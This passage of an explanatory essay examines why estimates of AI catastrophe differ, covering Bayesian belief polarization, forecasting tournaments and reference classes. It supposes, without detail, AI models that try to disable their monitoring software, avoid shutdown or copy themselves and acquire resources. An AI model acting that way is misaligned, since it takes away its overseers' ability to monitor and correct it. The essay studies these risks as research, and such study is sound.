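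One comparison is between LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates are near opposite ends of the published range. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were roots. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones. They also disagree about whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt. The models labelled this last dispute factual, but the two could agree on the whole history of technology and still disagree about whether it applies to AI. Some of the 19% may therefore also be disagreements about interpretation.

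Koçak and colleagues see their result as consistent with an earlier project in which opposing experts debated directly. But their method covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be the ones that persuaded them, and only guests on one podcast with a strong interest in technology. The pairs can also join statements made years apart, even though the optimists' common argument that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence meant something different in 2018 than in 2026.

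For 76% of conclusions, the language models also supplied at least one premise that the guest had not stated. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked only how well the models had extracted arguments from the summaries. For the later step of finding disagreements and sorting them into types, the main evidence of reliability is how often the models agreed with one another.

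A more basic problem is that none of the five types corresponds to a prior. Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models labelled this a value judgement and labelled his unstated premise, that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim, as factual. Together the two premises amount to a low prior. Forecasts and causal claims can also express priors. For example, "superintelligence will arrive gradually" is part of a hypothesis about the future, not evidence for it. So although the study suggests that the two sides do not mainly disagree about facts, it can't show whether they start from different priors or interpret the evidence differently.

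### How one test result can push two people apart

Suppose a laboratory's safety test catches a new model trying to switch off the software that monitors it. Carla and David can both be reasoning correctly if she thinks this shows that training produces bad goals and he thinks it shows that testing works.

Suppose, for simplicity, that catastrophe happens if AI systems have bad goals and the tests for those goals are weak, and not otherwise. Carla and David agree on how likely the test was to catch the model in each situation. Before the result, both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, but for different reasons. Carla thought there was a 12.5% chance of bad goals and only a 20% chance that the tests were strong. David thought there was a 50% chance of bad goals but an 80% chance that the tests were strong. Both treated the two questions as independent.

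| Goals | Tests | Chance of catching the model | Carla before | Carla after | David before | David after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Strong | 80% | 2.5% | 34.8% | 40% | 91.4% |
| Bad | Weak (catastrophe) | 20% | 10% | 34.8% | 10% | 5.7% |
| Good | Strong | 2% | 17.5% | 6.1% | 40% | 2.3% |
| Good | Weak | 2% | 70% | 24.3% | 10% | 0.6% |

Carla's probability of bad goals rises from 12.5% to 70%, and her probability of catastrophe from 10% to 35%. David already thought bad goals quite likely, so he learns mostly about the tests. His confidence in them rises from 80% to 94%, and his probability of catastrophe falls to 6%.

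Their likelihood ratios differ because they disagree about why a catastrophe would not happen. Both give the result a 20% probability if catastrophe is coming. Carla thinks that if it isn't, the reason is usually that the goals are good and there is nothing to catch, so she gives the result a probability of about 4% in that case. David thinks strong tests may prevent the catastrophe, so he gives it 37%. The result therefore multiplies Carla's odds of catastrophe by 4.8 and David's by 0.55.

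Psychologists use the term *belief polarization* for cases in which two people with opposing beliefs both become more confident after seeing the same data. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show that this sometimes follows from Bayes' rule, though it often looks like bias. They use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how hypotheses, other factors and data depend on one another. If two people consider a single yes-or-no hypothesis and agree on the likelihoods, any evidence must move their probabilities in the same direction. But when another factor affects what the evidence means, as the quality of the tests does here, their probabilities can move in opposite directions. In simulations that Jern, Chang and Kemp report in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, polarization was relatively common among the Bayesian models they considered.

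That doesn't mean every case of polarization is rational. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that a standard Bayesian can't predict the direction in which their own opinion will move on average. Before the test, Carla thought there was a 5.75% chance that it would catch the model and raise her estimate to 34.8%. Otherwise, her estimate would fall to 8.5%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average exactly 10%. David's average is also 10%, but his estimate falls if the test catches something and rises to 12.3% if it doesn't.

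This suggests a rough check on people who follow AI news. If someone can tell in advance that next year's developments will make them more worried, or less worried, whatever happens, they are not updating as the standard theory requires. Dorst believes such predictable shifts can still be rational, but only if we give up some of the standard Bayesian assumptions.

More tests might not reduce the disagreement either. Suppose researchers run thousands of tests and new models misbehave in 70% of them. One person thinks a rate near 70% is ten times as likely if the models are dangerous as if they are safe, while another thinks it is equally likely in both cases. If both started with a 10% probability that the models are dangerous, the first is now at 53% and the second is still at 10%. Both expect a 70% chance of misbehaviour in the next test, and more tests of the same kind would only measure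 that rate more precisely.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study this kind of disagreement in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. Savage's theorem assumes that people know how often each signal would appear under each hypothesis, but the paper lets them be slightly unsure of those frequencies. The same long-run record can then arise under either hypothesis, and people's final opinions depend on how plausible each person finds that record under each hypothesis.

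They prove that however small this uncertainty is, it can leave each person almost sure of learning the truth and also almost sure that they will end up with significantly different beliefs. In an example that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) takes from their work, whenever one person finds the record informative, the other finds it uninformative, so they end up disagreeing whatever the record turns out to be. The result doesn't hold for every kind of uncertainty. In one standard version of the model, it holds only if people take seriously the possibility of large errors in their assumptions. If they treat large errors as extremely improbable, as a bell curve implies, a little uncertainty causes only a little disagreement.

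Acemoglu and colleagues defend their assumption with the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. If the inspectors find it everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, someone who hears that every AI system fails a certain safety test might reasonably suspect the test and become less worried.

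The theorem's most surprising feature is that tiny uncertainties can matter, but this is probably not very important for AI, where the uncertainty is large because nobody has established how often a dangerous generation of models would misbehave in tests. The theorem also concerns facts that the signals never fully reveal, such as a system's goals. People could disagree about those forever, but not about whether an event happens by a deadline.

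### Whether a disputed likelihood is a disputed prior

Carla and David gave catastrophe the same prior, saw the same test result and made no mistakes, yet ended more than three bits apart. They interpreted the result differently because they had disagreed about the goals and the tests from the start. Those earlier beliefs, shown in the "before" columns of the table, are priors too.

The same holds for any two strict Bayesians who have the same information. A complete prior, the kind Aumann's theorem uses, already fixes the likelihoods, so people who disagree about a likelihood have different complete priors.

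The gap between Carla and David comes entirely from priors if "prior" means the complete prior, but not at all if it means only the probability of catastrophe. Under the broader meaning, though, any disagreement between two error-free Bayesians with the same information comes from priors, so we learn nothing about AI in particular by saying that this one does.

Using the broader meaning also makes it harder to see which evidence would help. Carla and David disagree about how good the tests are, and researchers can study that. Suppose strong tests catch 80% of models with bad goals and weak tests catch 20%, and researchers deliberately train ten such models. If the tests catch eight of them, both estimates of catastrophe fall below 0.1%. If they catch only two, Carla's estimate rises from 35% to 59% and David's from 6% to 91%. David ends up more worried than Carla because he already thought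 bad goals were likely and was relying on the tests to catch them.

Carla might object that models deliberately trained to have bad goals are easier to catch than models that developed them unnoticed. The argument would then move to this narrower question, which further experiments may be able to test. Describing the original disagreement as a difference in priors could easily have made it seem like a matter of temperament that no experiment could affect.

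The word "prior" is more useful in its narrower sense, the probability of the hypothesis itself before the evidence is considered, with likelihoods treated separately. People can then disagree about what the evidence means while agreeing on how probable catastrophe was beforehand. Their likelihoods will still depend on other background beliefs, which are sometimes as hard to test as the original question.

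### Conclusions people have not yet drawn

So far, Carla and David have been perfect reasoners. Standard probability theory assumes that people see every logical consequence of what they believe, a property known as *logical omniscience*. The essay on non-canonical probabilities explicitly assumes that the ideal reasoner has both this property and unlimited computing power. Real people have neither, so some of their disagreement may come from conclusions they haven't reached yet.

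Suppose Carla sees the test result, correctly works out that bad goals are now 70% likely, and gives a 70% chance of catastrophe. David reminds her that she also believes strong tests would prevent catastrophe. By her own reckoning, the tests are now strong in half the cases where the goals are bad, so her estimate should be 35%. David's argument halves her estimate without giving her any new evidence about AI.

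An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from such a conversation. In the earlier example, B raised their estimate from 1% to 10% after reading the theoretical case for AI risk. If the case contained only deductions from things B already knew, an ideal version of B would already have made them, and reading it would not have changed their estimate. For a real person, reading an argument can have much the same effect as making an observation, and it may be hard to tell afterwards which changed their mind.

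The essay suggests that if the current evidence can't outweigh even a perfect reasoner's priors, it can't outweigh those of limited humans either. That may be true, but people's stated estimates don't depend only on their priors and evidence. In the survey whose results depended heavily on the form of the question, many respondents had probably not worked out what they believed. Careful thought could remove that kind of disagreement even if the evidence favoured neither side.

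Argument can also mislead people. Of the seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, four depend on a fifth, about whether capabilities will grow gradually. A listener who finds Yampolskiy more convincing on all five, and doubles the odds of catastrophe for each, multiplies the odds by 32. But the listener may have counted a single reason five times, when it justified doubling the odds only once. A listener who sided with LeCun could make the same mistake in the other direction.

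If much of the gap in p(doom) comes from unfinished reasoning, people with opposing views should give noticeably closer estimates after carefully discussing each other's arguments, even if neither side learns any new facts about AI.

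## The view that people hold different information, and two experiments that tested it

Careful discussion should also bring opponents closer if they disagree because each knows things the other doesn't. Two people with the same priors could interpret every fact in the same way and still give very different estimates, because one has read research, used an unreleased system or learned a skill that the other hasn't. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran two experiments in which people with opposing views spent weeks or months exchanging what they knew.

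### Who knows the safety research

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts know little about AI safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. Of the 111 who answered, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

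Field asked respondents about terms including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Many arguments for AI catastrophe depend on this idea, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 58% gave one of those two answers.

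Respondents who knew these terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

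That correlation is weak, with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and some of them make it their job. Field's safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.13 for the whole sample. Most of these researchers came from a fellowship programme in which Field also took part.

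This small group could produce the whole correlation even if learning about instrumental convergence had never changed anyone's mind. Its members would need to be only about 1.9 standard deviations more familiar with the term than everyone else. On Field's scale, that is roughly the difference between having heard of something and knowing it well, which seems plausible for people who study AI safety.

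Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued after it, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

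A longer event did lead some newcomers to raise their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard that lasted about an hour. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin raised objections. The survey asked for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, or about 0.4 bits. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

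This is what we would expect if arguments work like information, moving people who haven't heard them and leaving the rest where they were. But the newcomers and experts had arrived with similar estimates, and the newcomers should have started lower if unfamiliarity with the arguments kept people's estimates low. The newcomers had also chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they heard mainly one side's case, from one of the book's authors. A good sceptic might have moved them the other way.

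### Unreleased models and tacit skill

Staff at AI companies can use models before the public can, and may see test results that their employers never publish. If this access were the main cause of disagreement, people with more of it should generally give either higher or lower estimates than people with less. At the ends of the published range, the person outside the companies is more worried. Yampolskiy, who gives the highest estimates, works at a university, while LeCun, who is near the bottom, spent about twelve years at Meta, which builds large models. Hubinger has inside access, but worries mainly about systems that nobody has built yet.

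Secrets about particular models also don't stay relevant for long. Whatever alarmed an employee in early 2023 is probably now public or obsolete, so a disagreement that depended on it should have faded. Insiders may still know more than others about how fast the next systems are improving. That could matter to disagreements between people whose estimates are fairly close, such as Hubinger and Amodei's critics inside the industry. But explaining the ten-bit gap between LeCun and Hubinger would take a secret that is roughly 1,000 times more likely to exist if catastrophe is coming than if it is not.

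Some knowledge is hard to pass on even when people want to share it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit* knowledge. A researcher who has trained hundreds of models may have a sense of which faults go away with more work and which keep coming back, and a good forecaster may have a sense of how often a persuasive story about the future comes true. Neither can turn that sense into a list of facts, so a listener learns only the conclusion and has to decide how far to trust it. We can trust a weather forecaster's instincts because we can check hundreds of past forecasts, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

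### What honest exchange should do

If most of the gap comes from information that people can share, sharing it should remove most of the gap. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that people with the same prior eventually agree if they keep exchanging estimates, as Ann and Bob did over the four cards.

This usually takes little time. Different information almost always leads to slightly different probabilities, so each person can infer the other's information from an exact number. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, except in rare cases, both people need only a single step to reach the estimate they would have reached by sharing everything they knew. Real people give round numbers, from which others can infer much less.

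The rare cases show why it helps to share reasons as well as estimates. Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the probability that the two coins match. Each says one half whatever their own coin shows, so they agree immediately and learn nothing. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that, in other cases, two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree.

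In a fair test, people must therefore exchange arguments and facts as well as estimates, and have enough time to absorb them. Such a test can't isolate the effect of unshared information, because discussion may also help people finish their reasoning. But if their estimates stay far apart, neither unshared information nor unfinished reasoning can explain much of the gap, at least among the people tested and for information they can put into words.

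### The 2022 tournament

The first experiment, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 169 people took part. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers.

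The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so for distant questions the organisers also had participants predict one another's forecasts.

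The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, a difference of about 3 bits. For a catastrophe caused by AI, meaning the death of at least 10% of all people within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, a difference of about 2.6 bits. The difference in extinction forecasts was largest for AI, but experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every other cause, including nuclear and biological weapons, so part of the gap may have little to do with what anyone knew about AI.

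Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if people mostly look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially on questions where they run little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried other participants would be about the long run.

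The first observation is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely believes that the danger will come from later, more capable systems would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to dismiss, because a person who overestimates how many others share their view has misjudged some evidence that should have made them less confident. Track records give little reason to defer to either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

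Some readers suspected that the participants had exchanged little information. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many of them had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that discussing those arguments alongside a dozen other questions was not enough for them to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and felt unprepared to explain to sceptics why recent progress in AI mattered.

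### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute designed its second experiment partly to answer these criticisms. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the experiment, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

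The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all given AI extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

They worked much harder on the question than anyone could have in the tournament. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in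 AI risk, including one from Google DeepMind.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, the population stayed below 1 million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Ratio of odds | Gap in bits |
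|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 0.10% | 333 | 8.4 |
| End | 20% | 0.12% | 208 | 7.7 |

At the end, the concerned group's odds were 1 to 4 and the sceptics' were about 1 to 832, which differ by a factor of 208. Over the eight weeks, the gap between the groups had narrowed by about 0.7 bits, from 8.4 to about 7.7.

Not all of this small change came from exchanging information. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the political response to AI as their reason. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and governments and the public were starting to take the risk more seriously than these participants had expected. Only one of the six mentioned learning something about the evidence for extinction itself, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates because they had changed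 their minds, one raised theirs to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs.

The two groups seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, both named the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence among the best arguments for low risk, and rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on developers to be incautious among the best arguments for high risk. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without appreciating why others find it convincing. Even so, it is unlikely that the sceptics stayed near 0.1% because nobody had told them why others were worried.

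### The search for cruxes

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds about the main question. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, nearly all about whether an event would happen by 2030. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and what probability they would give existential catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the probability each person should give catastrophe if the event did not happen.

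They scored the questions in two ways. The *value of information* measures how much a person should expect the answer to change their own estimate. The *value of discrimination* measures how much the answer should be expected to reduce the disagreement between two people.

One of the best questions on the second measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the question's score for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The pair with the median score were a sceptic and a concerned participant, given the aliases Blake and Yael respectively.

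| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining their two forecasts gives about a 22% chance that testers find these abilities. Weighting the gap under each outcome by that outcome's probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, down from 22.7. Learning the answer removes 5.35% of the disagreement on the logarithmic score that Rosenberg and colleagues use, but less than 2% when measured in bits.

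Most of the expected reduction comes from the possibility that testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If they do find these abilities, Blake's estimate hardly changes and the gap grows. Other sceptics would react more strongly. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, or by more than three bits, but saw only a 1% chance that testers would find the abilities.

The groups can therefore expect different futures even when the score is low. The median concerned participant gave this finding a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. For someone who trusted both groups equally, a positive result would favour the concerned group's view of AI by 25 to 1, while a negative one would favour the sceptics' by only 1.3 to 1. These forecasts are evidence against the claim that the two groups make the same predictions about the near future. But being right about AI in 2030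 would not prove that a group was right about extinction by 2100, and few participants would change their estimates as much as those odds suggest.

Confidence also limits how much a person can expect to learn. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher, because their expected future estimate must equal their present one. No single question was likely to close most of the gap. Several together might, but the organisers didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened at once, and the scores for related questions can't simply be added.

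Some popular topics mattered very little. Learning whether AI speeds up American economic growth by 2030, for example, would not change the median estimate in either group. Participants cared more about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, but they disagreed about what the answer would mean. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near. Telling both sides the growth figures would not settle this disagreement, which is the kind that Carla and David had over the safety test.

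The groups also disagreed about whose judgement counts as evidence. If several well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the concerned group would become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates at all. The sceptics would learn most from a change of mind among superforecasters, which mattered less to the concerned group. This disagreement makes tacit knowledge especially hard to pass on, because a listener who can't check an expert's intuition has to trust the expert.

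All these scores depend on people knowing how they would react to future events, and there are signs that they did not. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them became noticeably less worried that spring because of the political response. The organisers also asked what participants would think if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe in that situation was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. The second figure was lower than their estimate without any such incidents. The 5% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how much one answer might help.

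### Where the groups nearly agreed

The 7.7 bits apply to one narrowly defined event. When the organisers asked about other outcomes, the gap was sometimes much smaller.

| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% | 9.4 |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 4.1 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 5.5 |
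| Any of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 2.7 |
| Any of those outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 0.6 |

The very bad outcomes in the last two rows include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. Replacing existential catastrophe with this wider set reduces the gap between the groups from 7.7 bits to 2.7, and then extending the deadline by nine centuries reduces it further to 0.6. The wider definition therefore narrows the gap more than the longer deadline does, although Rosenberg and colleagues put more emphasis on time.

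The agreement over 1,000 years may be partly a coincidence. The concerned group put nearly all the risk before 2100, while the sceptics put most of it after 2200, so the two groups may have given similar totals while imagining quite different events. Many participants also stressed that they had little confidence in such distant forecasts.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. In follow-up interviews, sceptics said that some important tasks might still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use powerful systems widely. The groups also disagreed about how likely such systems were to develop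 goals that would lead them to kill everyone.

### Worldview and the burden of proof

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of theoretical reasoning are poor guides to the future. The concerned participants trusted such reasoning more, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had been disastrous for many less intelligent species.

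This affected where each side placed the burden of proof. Both agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on surviving alongside something smarter than themselves. The burden of proof works much like a prior here, as it does in Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof.

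A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described how this affects the calculation. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, so extinction looks unlikely. Concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities, so survival looks unlikely. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method puts the probability of extinction at 3% and the second puts it at 97%. Two people who are equally unsure about every step on their lists can end up almost ten bits apart because of how they set up the problem.

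The word "worldview" is easy to overinterpret, because much of what it covers is the disagreement left over after the other explanations failed. It can include different priors, likelihoods and ideas about whom to trust. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups reasoned differently about more than AI, but say they don't know why. They list professional training, personality and social incentives among the possible causes.

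### What the failure to converge leaves open

If facts and arguments that people can put into words had accounted for even half of the original gap, the collaboration should have closed about four bits, enough to move the median sceptic from 0.10% to 1.6% with no movement on the other side. The actual change was 0.7 bits, some of it due to political news. So for these 22 people, little of the disagreement came from not knowing each other's case, or from unfinished reasoning that eight weeks of discussion could have corrected.

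The sceptics were not typical, however, because the organisers had in effect selected people whom the arguments didn't persuade. They had already spent months in the tournament without becoming worried, and anyone persuaded by then would no longer have qualified as a sceptic. Newcomers might change their estimates much more, as some did at Harvard. The groups were also small. The median of eleven estimates is the sixth-highest, so one or two people changing their minds can shift it noticeably.

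Participants also had little to gain from being right about 2100, because the project paid them by the hour and nobody will be able to score their main forecast for decades. Those who cared about their reputation among colleagues could lose more by changing sides than by being wrong.

Fifteen of the 22 changed their estimates for reasons other than a typing error, which is some evidence against stubbornness. Opponents in other fields often hold on to their views as well. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the people arguing about AI could run no experiment that would settle the question.

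In April 2023, almost anyone could also have predicted which group would still be giving the higher estimate at the end of May. The economist Robin Hanson's *We Can't Foresee* explains that such a predictable disagreement should be impossible between two Bayesians with the same prior. If one of them could tell the other, "I think it will rain, but in an hour you will think it won't", the speaker would already have a reason to lower their own estimate. So the participants either had different priors, in the wide sense that includes likelihoods, or were not treating each other's opinions as ideal reasoners would, but the experiment doesn't show which.

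Also, not everyone shared everything they knew. A concerned participant with the alias Ume thought that cleverly combining existing methods, with enough computing power, could produce superintelligence, but was "not comfortable with speculating in much more detail in a relatively public setting". If Ume had a specific and convincing idea, the sceptics could not judge it. Eighty hours of reading and discussion could not give the sceptics whatever sense of the technology a researcher gains from years of building it, or give the concerned group a superforecaster's experience of failed predictions.

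A different experiment could test for this kind of information. A laboratory could let sceptical forecasters work with its unreleased models and safety teams for several months under a confidentiality agreement, while a similar group only read about that work. If the forecasters inside became much more or much less worried than those outside, then part of the disagreement would depend on information that the collaboration could not pass on.

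## Choosing a reference class

When the two camps of 2023 argued about the burden of proof, one appealed to humanity's long survival and the other to what humans had done to less intelligent species. Each was using a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate a base rate for a new one. Good forecasters usually start with a base rate and adjust it for whatever is unusual about the case. But the reference classes proposed for AI give such different rates that two forecasters could follow this method carefully and still start many bits apart.

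### A problem for every account of probability

Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a particular 60-year-old woman, who smokes and runs marathons, will die within ten years. Smokers her age die at a higher rate than average, and marathon runners at a lower one. The insurer could look at smokers who run marathons, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate, and if the insurer keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain only her. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but the insurer can't use that advice to choose between the smokers and the runners.

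Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects other accounts of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. The classical account counts equally possible cases, so its answer depends on how someone divides them up. The logical account measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, which depends on how someone describes the evidence, much as the description languages discussed earlier changed the weight of each model. Even a propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, varies with the description of the set-up.

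Subjectivists, who define a probability as a person's degree of belief, avoid the reference class problem if their only rule is that beliefs must be consistent with each other. But LeCun's 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99.9% are then equally acceptable, and the theory provides no basis for choosing between them. If subjectivists also require beliefs to match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies, and that means choosing a reference class.

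Hájek suggests treating all probabilities as conditional. The woman has one probability of dying given that she smokes and another given that she runs, but no unconditional probability of dying. This clears up the philosophical puzzle, but Hájek concedes that the insurer still has to decide which facts to condition on. A Bayesian would reply that the insurer should use everything it knows about her, which is right in principle but requires a prior over every combination of facts, including combinations for which there are no statistics.

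### The classes people propose for AI

The most obvious class is new technologies. People have invented thousands of them, and none has wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low prior. Critics reply that hardly any of those inventions could plan or act without a human operator. They prefer to count only inventions that could plausibly have threatened everyone. That class is much smaller, so the lack of catastrophes in it is weaker evidence that the risk is low.

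People worried about AI often choose species that met a more capable one as their reference class. Nick Bostrom has compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. About half of all large animal species, such as mammoths, disappeared in the millennia after humans reached them. Critics object that people, unlike those animals, are designing the more capable party and can test it before they rely on it. The species that disappeared also suffered from hunting and disease, which may have no counterpart in AI.

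The fate of other human species might be a closer comparison. Modern humans may have helped wipe out the Neanderthals, one of roughly 18 species in the genus *Homo*, which would give a crude rate of about 6%. But researchers disagree about how much the climate contributed to their extinction, and Neanderthals also interbred with modern humans, so it isn't clear that even this case should count.

A prior can depend heavily on how the reference class is defined. For example, a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies about a 0.01% chance of extinction per century. But if living species die out as their conservation status suggests, about 16% of mammal species will be gone within a hundred years, a rate almost 11 bits higher. Someone who sees humanity as an ordinary mammal would start from the lower rate, while someone who sees it as a mammal sharing a planet with something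 more capable would start from the higher one.

Conquests, such as the European conquest of the Americas, suggest that a modest advantage in weapons and organisation can be enough to take over a continent. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because conquered peoples usually survived in some form. Some critics think the comparison overstates the risk, because conquerors arrived with aims of their own, which AI systems may not have, while others think it understates the risk, because conquerors wanted labour and local allies, which AI systems may not need.

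Sceptics also put warnings about AI in the class of past predictions of doom, all of which have failed. But most of those predictions came from prophecy, or from theories that have nothing to do with AI. Their failure is a good reason to generally distrust people who predict the end of the world, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular argument is sound.

Nearly all these objections rest on a belief about AI. The comparison with mammoths seems natural to someone who expects AI systems to pursue goals of their own, and strained to someone who expects them to remain tools. A person may therefore choose a base rate partly because it supports a conclusion they already favor, and then count the two as separate reasons.

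### Turning the classes into probabilities

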